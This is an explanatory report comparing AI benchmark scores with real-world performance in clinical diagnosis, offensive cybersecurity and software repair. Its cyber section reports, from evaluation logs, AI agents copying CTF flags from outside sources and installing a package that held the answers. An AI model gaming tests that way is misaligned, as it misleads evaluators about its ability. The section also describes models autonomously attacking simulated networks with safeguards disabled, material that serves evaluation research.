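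*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* suggests another explanation, that the marking schemes reward long answers. On five vignettes about managing patients, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary reference tools. Most questions in the example marking scheme gave points for each correct item and deducted none for unnecessary ones. In the emergency study, everyone was limited to five diagnoses, which would have removed some of the model's advantage even if the patients had been as unusual as those in the conferences.

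List length can't explain the whole difference, because o3 also led by 36 points when only the first choice counted. The lead over physicians probably narrows on routine cases, but nobody has tested the same model and the same physicians on both kinds of case with the same marking, so we can't say by how much.

The two physicians were also internists, not emergency doctors. Panthagani (2026), in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, notes that emergency doctors have much more practice at listing diagnoses from very little information. The model's lead was largest at the stages emergency doctors handle and smallest at admission, which is an internist's usual work, so emergency doctors might have narrowed the lead at triage. But Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, also says that emergency doctors deliberately fill their lists with potentially fatal diseases, even when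 something harmless is more likely. That would have lowered their scores in this study, so we don't know whether they would have done better or worse than the internists.

### Patients with a sore knee or a cough

Most people who need a diagnosis never see an intensive care unit. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) on people with non-emergency complaints at a primary care clinic of the same Boston hospital, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. AMIE interviews a patient by text chat and then suggests possible diagnoses. Each patient talked to it up to five days before an appointment. A physician watched each conversation and could stop it, but none had to be stopped for safety.

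Of the 100 patients who finished the chat, 98 went to their appointment. Eight weeks later, three internists read each patient's record and chose the most reasonable final diagnosis. AMIE had listed up to seven candidate diagnoses for each patient. The list included an exact or very close match for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), and the match was in the top three for 73 (75%) and in first place for 55 (56%).

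A separate group of physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's own clinicians, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. With 98 patients, the study could have missed a modest difference in diagnostic quality.

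The clinicians also had more information than AMIE. They could examine the patient, read the medical record and look at AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, attribute AMIE's weaker plans to this lack of context. That seems plausible, because someone who can't examine a sore knee has more reason to order a scan. To hide the source of each list, the researchers also cut both lists to the length of the shorter one, which usually removed some suggestions that AMIE would have given a patient.

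*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarizes an earlier trial by Tu and colleagues in which actors played patients in 159 scripted scenarios. AMIE's top three diagnoses included the right one in 90% of the scenarios, compared with 76% for primary care physicians. In the clinic, its top-three score was lower, at 75%, and it had no significant lead over the clinicians.

The drop occurred even though the clinic version used a newer model, Gemini 2.5. A scripted patient has one illness, knows the relevant facts and has an answer written in advance, much like a published case. The lead probably also shrank because the physicians in the actor study had to work by text chat, which was unfamiliar to them, while those in the clinic saw patients in their usual way.

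### The clinic patients were selected too

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent appointments during the study, and the 98 patients in the analysis are about 7% of that number. The researchers admitted only adults who were already patients of the clinic, had English listed as their primary language, used the clinic's online portal and had a computer other than a phone. Each had to have a single main complaint that clinic staff had judged not to be an emergency. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Patients also had to agree to take part, and the researchers paid participants $25 at first and later $50.

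The volunteers were younger than the clinic's usual patients. People over 60 made more than half of urgent visits, whereas 51% of the participants were under 50. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients took longer, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had more illnesses and took more medicines. Leaving many of them out probably made AMIE's task easier.

A selection rule can remove the kind of cases that make ordinary practice difficult. The clinic had recorded a reason for each patient's visit, but during the chat two patients turned out to want help with something else. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem, so both met the exclusion criteria and left the study. A clinic doctor would still have had to deal with those concerns.

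Another problem is that no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and in many of these cases it was only what the clinician had presumed. Keeping these cases, which a benchmark would leave out, makes the sample more realistic. But most of the clinicians who returned the survey had been able to read AMIE's transcript, including its suggested diagnoses, before the visit. If a clinician adopted one of the suggestions and wrote it in the record, the internists who reviewed that record could have counted AMIE as right because it had influenced the clinician.

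AMIE did somewhat better on the patients without a confirming test, though the difference wasn't significant. The difference could arise because AMIE influenced the answers or because those patients had simpler complaints. AMIE's accuracy was still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, so any such influence can't account for most of its score.

### Are conference scores a lower bound?

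The conference cases are harder than ordinary ones, because they lean toward rare diseases and physicians do much worse on them than they did on the emergency patients. But a model that can solve the hardest published cases won't necessarily do at least as well on ordinary patients. If that always followed, o3's 84% would be a lower bound, and the warnings about teachable cases would be wrong about the direction of the error.

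Buckley and colleagues provide further support. They divided each conference case into the successive events of the patient's illness, such as the months at home before admission, and asked models for a diagnosis after each one. After the first event, o3's list of diagnoses included the right one in only 27% of cases.

| | Earliest information | Full account |
|---|---|---|
| Conference cases, o3 (exact diagnosis, list of ten) | 27% | 84% |
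| Emergency patients, o1 (exact or very close, list of five) | 67% | 82% |

Given only the start of the story, models scored 40 points higher on ordinary patients than on conference cases. The comparison is rough, because the models and marking differ and a patient at triage is usually further along in the illness than one who has just noticed a symptom at home. But the gap is large, and it is what we would expect if emergency patients mostly have common diseases that a nurse's note is enough to suggest.

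The lower-bound argument fails anyway, because a model in use won't always have as much information as a conference case provides. The right-hand column shows the effect. By the end of the case presentation, o3 had so much information that it did about as well on the conferences as o1 did on the emergency patients. On the same scale, o1's triage score was 21 points below the supposed lower bound, and the drop is 9 points even at the low end of the interval. AMIE's first choice was right for 56% of people with everyday complaints, no better than o3's 60% on the conferences, because AMIE had no examination, tests or records to work from.

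The argument would be sound if the model had equally complete information in both settings. A hospital that plans to use a model only after a full work-up could reasonably be encouraged by the conference scores, and o1's results at admission are consistent with that. A company that wants to put a model at the front desk can't rely on those scores in the same way. Conferences also don't contain the hardest patients. At the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, GPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis for only 13% of patients.

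### Messy notes, and the rest of a doctor's job

Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on the *Science* study, drew a stronger conclusion from the emergency results. "It works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department," Rodman told NPR in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*. According to Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, Rodman had expected a fun experiment that wouldn't work very well.

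The study shows that o1's ability didn't depend entirely on an editor choosing the facts. Busy staff wrote the triage and emergency notes before anyone was sure of the diagnosis, so they couldn't have selected details to fit it. At triage, o1 still gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for two-thirds of the patients, and it outscored both physicians.

The study doesn't show how much messy notes reduce accuracy, because it didn't also test o1 on tidy versions of the same 76 records. Comparing the results with those from the conference cases doesn't isolate that effect, because the two sets also differed in the diseases, the amount of information and the marking.

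The records could also have been messier. Each covered one emergency visit and the start of a hospital stay, and a nurse or doctor had already decided what to ask and what to write down. Rodman conceded to NPR that the model would probably have been less impressive with records from a month-long hospital stay. Rodman also told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that models are good at combining information a physician has gathered, but not at examining the patient, phoning other people or investigating.

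Panthagani's more basic objection is that naming the final diagnosis isn't an emergency doctor's main task. This objection would apply however messy the notes were. Suppose a patient with chest pain turns out to have heartburn. A doctor who listed five dangerous causes and ruled them out has done the job well but scores badly on the Bond scale, while a model that lists heartburn scores 5 even if it left out heart attacks.

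Brodeur and colleagues accept much of this. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about how urgently to treat patients and where to send them. These limits weaken any claim that o1 can do an emergency doctor's work, but not the narrower finding that it could suggest good diagnoses from unedited notes. The narrower finding is the relevant one for judging whether conference cases exaggerate diagnostic skill.

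A better test for triage would count how often the model misses a deadly disease, as Panthagani suggests. Brodeur and colleagues tried something like this, but on 18 teaching cases from a training course for doctors. In those cases, o1-preview identified a median of 92% of the diagnoses that experts had said nobody should miss. That wasn't significantly better than GPT-4, attending physicians or trainees, even though o1-preview was far ahead of them at writing up its reasoning on cases from the same course. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a large lead on one measure may not carry over to the one that matters most in an emergency.

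The results from the 76 emergency patients don't settle the question either. At triage, o1 failed to list an exact or very close diagnosis for 25 of them. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, complained in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study doesn't analyze which patients these were. With so few errors, the researchers could hardly have compared old and young patients reliably, but they could have reported how many of the 25 had a condition that needed immediate treatment.

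Diagnostic accuracy also doesn't account for unnecessary tests. On the conference cases, physicians judged that o1-preview had chosen the correct next test in 87.5% of 136 cases and a helpful one in another 11%. But here too, the scoring didn't penalize ordering too many tests. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan as helpful.

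In the clinic, where evaluators did judge cost and practicality, AMIE's plans were worse than the clinicians'. AMIE is a different system and had less information than the clinicians, so this isn't a direct check on o1-preview. But Brodeur has seen the same tendency, and told Angelo that AI often suggests unnecessary tests that could do more harm than good. This problem is hard to see in a conference case, because the patient has already had the tests that mattered and nobody has to undergo any others the AI suggests.

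## Capture-the-flag challenges and real computer systems

Someone who enters a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest knows from the start that every system has a way in, because the designer put it there. A security tester working for a company doesn't know whether one exists, and may spend a week on a network and find nothing, either because there was nothing to find or because a week was too short.

### What a challenge designer guarantees

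| A challenge | A real system |
|---|---|
| A flaw exists | There may be no usable flaw, and nobody knows beforehand |
| A good solver can find it in the time allowed | The search has no natural end |
| The system is small, and much of it matters | Most components have nothing to do with any flaw |
| The flag confirms success | Someone has to check whether a suspected flaw is real and serious |
| Nobody responds to the attack | Staff and software may notice the intruder and respond |

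*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge involving a login page with two flaws. The solver gets the page's address and eight files, two of which contain the flaws. A company's network has far more files, almost all of which would be irrelevant.

Solvers also never have to decide that a system has no exploitable flaws. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told AI agents to give up if they believed a challenge was unsolvable. The researchers had already solved all 30 challenges by hand, so giving up was always a mistake. On a real system, giving up is often the right decision, and an agent that can't make that decision will waste money or report flaws that don't exist.

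These guarantees should mostly raise scores, but some features of CTFs lower them. Designers make challenges difficult on purpose, while a real break-in may need only an ordinary mistake that nobody has fixed. The guarantees can also fail. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found faults such as missing files in 26 of the 210 problems in NYU CTF Bench, an older collection they prepared for the experiments in *CTFusion*. A challenge that nobody can solve lowers every system's score, regardless of the system's ability.

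### Forty tasks from four competitions

Zhang and colleagues built Cybench from 40 professional-level tasks from the HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert competitions. They wanted tasks that were recent, resembled real security work and varied widely in difficulty. Many published challenges no longer run or can't be solved as distributed, so the researchers deliberately filtered for solvability by adding a solution script to each task and using it to check that the task worked.

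They measured difficulty by *first solve time*, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original contest. It ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. A measured time is more objective than the points contest organizers assign, usually before anyone has tried the challenge. But it describes only the fastest team, and most teams may never finish. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a contest challenge that only 4.1% of 1,096 teams solved. A challenge that no team solved would have no first solve time.

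In 2024, the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%). Of the tasks with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model. No model solved a task with a longer first solve time. Each model had a single attempt of at most 15 steps, which probably contributed to the sharp cut-off.

Zhang and colleagues also led the models through each task with a series of questions, such as which file contained the flaw. These questions give a task some of the narrative completeness of a published medical case. The average success rate across the eight models rose only from 9.7% to 10.9%, while older medical models gained far more from having their evidence collected for them. The 2024 models probably gained less because they couldn't carry out the harder steps even when they knew where to look.

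Cybench no longer separates the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of the scale by that spring.

### Recorded flaws in real software

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built *CVE-Bench* because they thought contest tasks were too abstract. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalog of known security flaws. They considered every flaw published between May 1 and June 14, 2024, and kept 40 that were rated "critical", affected free, open-source web applications, and could be reproduced. Setting up and reproducing each flaw usually took them 5 to 24 hours.

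The best team of agents exploited five of the 40 flaws (13%) within five attempts, even when given a description of each flaw. Success rates were far higher on earlier collections of real flaws, but those collections held at most 25 flaws and tested only one type of attack on each. An agent of the kind Zhang and colleagues had used on Cybench succeeded on one of the 40 CVE-Bench flaws. It had solved up to seven in 40 contest tasks with a single attempt. The two studies may have used different models, and one success is too few to give a precise ratio, but the gap was probably real.

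Even the 13% may be too high for recorded web flaws in general. A critical rating partly reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit, and the researchers had shown that every flaw in the benchmark could be exploited. They also gave the agents a list of eight possible goals and counted reaching any one of them as success.

A later comparison by Fan and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They ran the same simple agent with four open models on NYU CTF Bench, which contains university-level contest problems, and on a revised version of CVE-Bench. These are the success rates for a single attempt.

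| Model | Contest problems | Recorded flaws, description given | Recorded flaws, no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 30.4% | 26.1% | 18.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.5% | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.5% | 16.8% | 14.7% |

The four models averaged 19% on contest problems, 19% on recorded flaws with a description and 15% on recorded flaws without one. Working on real software therefore barely lowered their average score when someone else had already found the flaw. Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of the four, scored 12 points lower when it had to find the flaw itself, while Qwen's score didn't fall. The comparison is imperfect because the models may have seen old contest problems in training, and university-level problems are easier than those in Cybench.

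Scores on CVE-Bench rose quickly as models got stronger. OpenAI runs 34 of the benchmark's tasks and, according to Epoch AI, gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% on this subset in February 2026, less than a year after the 13% result. OpenAI used an earlier version of the benchmark that had validity problems, so the 90% can't be compared directly with the open models' scores. Even so, agents' early failure on CVE-Bench is a poor guide to what they can do now.

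### Old contests and live ones

Two studies from May 2026 examined whether success on CTF tasks overstated AI agents' abilities. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live contests with previously unpublished challenges. Agents using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a success rate of 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. When the researchers told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the older problems, the number solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 attempted. Remembered solutions therefore probably explain part of the gap, though the live challenges may also have been harder.

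Web access made the problem worse. The same agent solved 24.1% of the old problems with web search and 12.6% without it. A correct flag doesn't show how the solver got it, but in the logs, Lee and colleagues counted 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from an outside source and eight in which it used a published solution. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained the answers.

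Contamination of this kind comes from published answers, and a live contest avoids it while keeping all the designer's guarantees. The drop to 6.3% therefore suggests that some older CTF scores overstated the ability to solve even CTFs. It doesn't measure the difference between contests and real systems.

Bouchari and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 30 challenges with no official public solutions. Each model solved 19 (63%), which the researchers describe as well short of earlier reports that agents were close to human level on this type of task. However, they chose the 30 to cover many kinds of flaw, so their selection may have been harder than the full collection. Better models were also available by then.

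Their results also depend heavily on the counting rule. The simplest GPT-5 agent solved 19 challenges at least once in three attempts, but only 12 of them every time. Its success rate was 63% if one success in three attempts is enough, 50% for an average attempt, and 40% if all three must succeed. A criminal who can keep trying may care about the 63% figure, while a company that wants a dependable security tester would care more about the 40%.

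### Using a flaw and finding one

An attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Most cyber benchmarks test how well a model exploits a flaw, because their builders need a known flaw to create the test. Epoch AI distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them in its review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview.

The benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym both cover the use of known flaws, but they select those flaws differently. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine, all of which experts know or strongly suspect to be powerful enough to let an attacker run any code. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, and does not filter them in this way. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be used to run any code under the usual test conditions.

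According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. If the second score covers all 898 flaws and 65% of them are usable, the model succeeded on about 65% (42.4 / 65) of the flaws where success was possible. If 60% or 70% were usable, that figure would be 71% or 61%. In each case, over half of the model's failures would be on flaws that nobody could have used for this purpose. An unfiltered benchmark can therefore make a system look worse than it is, unless someone estimates how many items are impossible.

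The remaining gap has several possible causes. ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, but it turns off standard protections that ExploitBench leaves on, which should make it easier. OpenAI also rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws from the previous three months, and GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%. noze treats this drop as a measure of how much the older test exaggerated, which seems too strong because the newer flaws may be harder or less often usable. Still, the drop is large enough that familiarity with the older flaws probably played some part.

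Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one scale and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Since most of these benchmarks measure how well models exploit known flaws, Epoch concluded that the model was a clear advance in that skill.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Among 21 notable organizations, recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But the program included up to $100 million in model credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. According to the startup AISLE, some small open models could also spot several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding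 it in a large program.

A model may find little in a real system whose flaws have mostly been fixed, as happened with curl. Curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and other AI tools had reportedly scanned it before. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was particularly better at finding problems than earlier tools. Curl was an unusually hard test, so this result doesn't show how well the model does on ordinary software. But no CTF would include a system like curl, because a designer needs to know that there is a flaw to find.

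Benchmarks for finding flaws are also hard to build. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so researchers can't calculate what share of them a model found. Epoch judged Mythos Preview very capable at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but wasn't sure how much better it was than earlier models on the same budget. Its clearest practical gains were fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws were serious. Both save human work, but according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), people still need to direct such models and check their output.

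### A hardened network with no planted route

A CTF task usually tests one skill, while an attack on a company can require dozens of steps across many machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on such attacks in simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on expert-level CTF tasks 73% of the time. On The Last Ones, a range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, it completed the whole attack in only 3 of 10 attempts.

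The lower figure partly reflects the length of The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. If each step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded on 96.3% of steps would finish 30% of the time, and one that succeeded on 98.4% would finish 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them, but this calculation shows how a small improvement per step can change the result a lot. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

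The Last Ones was weakly defended, and AISI had built a route through it. AISI removed both advantages in a new range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range was meant to test whether models could find their own way through a network with no planted route. The design took five months. A security company helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security.

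AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that every run the two OpenAI models finished ended in success. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models had only the objective and worked out the rest by testing their own hypotheses and building tools.

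This result is the strongest evidence against the view that AI can only break into systems designed to be broken into. The models found a route even though they had no guarantee that one existed. However, several conditions favored them, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of them.

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Public versions might refuse to attack, though this doesn't affect what the models are able to do |
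| No person or AI system responded to the attack | The models could work for hours without anyone shutting them out |
| A router error gave them extra access | They could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines |
| One set of Windows protections was off | It didn't work well inside the simulation |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Some recent fixes were missing |
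| The goal was narrow | The models needed administrative control of one part of the network, and didn't have to steal data or cause damage |
| The network was small and had no cloud services | Most organizations use cloud services to manage accounts and security |

Of these, the router error complicates interpreting the result the most, because it removed part of the intended task. Nobody knows how often the models would have succeeded from the planned starting point. The small network's effect is harder to judge, because it had fewer irrelevant components than a real network but also lacked the neglected old systems that often make real networks easier to attack.

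Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78%, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI ran every test on the same network, which could be easier or harder than most.

AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the models' results. It didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

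### The remaining gap, and active defense

In 2025, CTF scores probably overstated agents' ability to attack real software by a factor of two or more. The evidence is thin. It consists mainly of the low CVE-Bench results and the drop in scores from old contests to live ones, and contamination caused part of that drop. The later results for four open models suggest the overstatement was much smaller when the agents already had a description of the flaw.

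The gap is now largest for finding unknown flaws in real products. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 well-defined challenges (91%) at least once. On real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none of the hardest. Counting a challenge as solved after one success in several attempts inflates the 91% figure, so the true gap may be smaller. The model also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are unreliable or that the groups are small.

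There is little sign that good CTF scores still overstate what models can do on simulated networks without active defenders. In less than a year, the best models have gone from failing to finish a weakly defended range to solving a hardened one every time.

None of these tests measured what happens when defenders respond. AISI pointed out in April that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines but had no security team. During a 15-hour run, a good team might have plenty of time to notice the attack and stop it, or the model might attract little attention. To find out, AISI could run the same range with a response team and record how often the model finishes before the team stops it.

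Even a low success rate could matter, because attempts are cheap. At $168 per run, an attacker would pay about $3,400 in model costs per success if defenders stopped 95% of runs and the attempts were independent. Attempts on a single network wouldn't be independent, because the defenders would learn from the early ones. But an attacker could try a different company each time, and would probably start with those that have no security team.

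## Curated bug collections and working software projects

Open-source software projects keep public records of most of what their developers do, so outsiders can see what a benchmark builder left out as well as what they included. Many of these projects use GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code. Users report a problem by opening an *issue*. Developers propose a change to the code as a *pull request*, and the people who run the project, called *maintainers*, decide whether to merge it. Projects often also have *tests*, which are short programs that run parts of the code and check the results.

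### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Researchers were collecting bugs from such records long before language models could fix them. Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java programs, dates from 2014. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) describes 357 bugs from five widely used projects, and a later version of the collection has 395 from six. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (Durieux, Madeiral and colleagues, 2019) explains how the builders chose the bugs. They used each project's bug tracker to identify changes that fixed a bug, then ran the tests with and without each fix to find bugs that made a test fail. Developers often make unrelated edits while fixing a bug, so the builders finally recreated the "before" and "after" versions to differ only in the fix.

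Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, applied a similar procedure to 12 popular Python projects to create tasks for language models.

| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 93,139 |
| Merged, linked to an issue, and changed the project's test files | 11,407 |
| Installed and ran, with a test that failed before the change and passed after it | 2,294 |

Only 2.5% of the pull requests passed every stage of filtering. Problems with installing or running the code alone generally removed about half of the candidates that reached the last stage. Jimenez and colleagues separated the tests from the rest of each change, but unlike the Defects4J builders, they didn't isolate the repair from other edits.

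The filters also changed the mix of projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 18% of the pull requests but 37% of the final tasks. The share from astropy, an astronomy library, fell from 10% to 4%. A model that is especially good at Django would therefore score higher on SWE-bench than on a random sample of pull requests from the same projects.

In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It writes a change, and hidden tests check whether it works. The median issue is 140 words long, and the human fix usually alters about 15 lines in a single function. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 2% of the tasks.

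Later builders lost candidates at the same filtering steps. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) started from 29.5 million pull requests in 145,000 projects. Requiring tests removed a large share of them, and requiring a linked issue cut the remainder by nearly a factor of ten. To recover some of the lost tasks, the builders generated problem statements from the pull request's description and the fix. This broadens the sample but reintroduces hindsight, because the problem statements are based partly on the solution.

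### Removing the vague and unfair tasks

A task can pass all of these filters and still be unfair. One SWE-bench issue reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required the function to issue a warning with specific wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see, so a sensible fix could still fail.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The company hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Three developers independently reviewed each task, judging whether the issue was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. If at least one reviewer found a serious fault, OpenAI discarded the task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, with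 some overlap. The review eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540, from which OpenAI chose 500.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI says the old score was too low because many of the original tasks were close to impossible. But the new set also has a smaller share of long tasks. Reviewers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the Verified tasks. OpenAI tried to keep as many long tasks as it could. If it kept every long task that passed the review, about 12% of long tasks passed, compared with about 37% of shorter ones.

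Easier tasks can't account for the whole increase, because scores also rose within each difficulty level, most clearly for the easiest tasks. But some of the rejected tasks must have been solvable. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 31.7% that passed review, those tasks contributed 10.5 points to its original score of 16%. The other 5.5 points must have come from the rejected tasks, so it solved about 8% of those. OpenAI acknowledges that the review was strict enough to discard some usable tasks.

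Each filter makes the marking fairer and removes something that developers deal with at work.

| Filter | What it does for the marking | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| A linked issue | Gives the model a written description of the problem | Work that starts from a conversation or a developer's own observation |
| A merged fix | Shows that the problem has a solution | Duplicate reports, mistaken reports and problems nobody has solved |
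| A test that fails before and passes after | Lets a script do the marking | Changes that no automatic test covers |
| An isolated change | Shows exactly which lines made the repair | Repairs tangled up with other edits |
| Human review | Protects valid solutions from unfair tests | Vague requests that a developer would have to clarify |

There is no obvious point at which to stop removing issues. A vague issue is a poor test item if hidden tests accept only one interpretation, but working out what someone wants is part of a developer's job. Removing vague issues prevents unfair marking, but it also means the test no longer measures that skill.

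### Reports with nothing left to fix

Requiring a failing test also guarantees that something is broken, but real projects receive many reports of problems that somebody has already fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 49% of bug reports can be duplicates.

Researchers took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the human-written fix to each, and then gave AI agents the original issue. The right response was to leave the working code alone, though agents could still edit tests and documentation. The agents had access to the project's history, where the fix was the latest change. They still made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and the software that ran it. The models were from 2025 and 2026 and included GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

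The agents could often recognize that a bug was already fixed if the instructions mentioned the possibility. When the researchers told them to reproduce the problem first and to change nothing if it was already gone, Sonnet 4.6 went from correctly leaving the code alone in 65% of cases to 80.5%, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 60.5% to 88.5%. The same instructions didn't noticeably lower their scores on ordinary SWE-bench tasks.

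But the instructions made the agents too passive when an earlier fix was wrong or incomplete. On 150 such tasks, Sonnet 4.6 already made no meaningful change in 71% of cases under the basic prompt, and the instructions raised this to 81%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77% to 94%. An ordinary SWE-bench score doesn't measure either weakness, because every task contains an untouched bug.

### What maintainers thought of the passing changes

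Scores on the same tasks also depend on who grades the solutions. In a March 2026 review, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects examined 296 AI-written changes. Two maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the others on the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The changes covered 95 tasks and came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, up to Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

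All the changes in the main analysis had passed the automated tests. The maintainers decided whether to merge each one or send it back, and they weren't told who had written it. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Standards may have changed since, and reviewers disagree about style, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad.

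To allow for this, the researchers divided every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted rate was 50%. After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their automated scores. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. Newer Claude models had fewer of the serious faults, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two maintainers, so that range may reflect how strict each person was.

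This gap mostly reflects how narrow the automated marking is. Both methods used the same tasks, so choosing easier bugs can't explain the 24 points. In the selection formula, *s* didn't change, but *a* fell because an answer now had to satisfy a maintainer as well as pass the tests to count as correct. The review doesn't show how the models would do on the 97.5% of pull requests that never became SWE-bench tasks.

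The researchers also caution that the result doesn't establish a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves, though they knew the changes had passed. On the other hand, they overlooked missing tests in the AI's changes, which they would normally have asked for.

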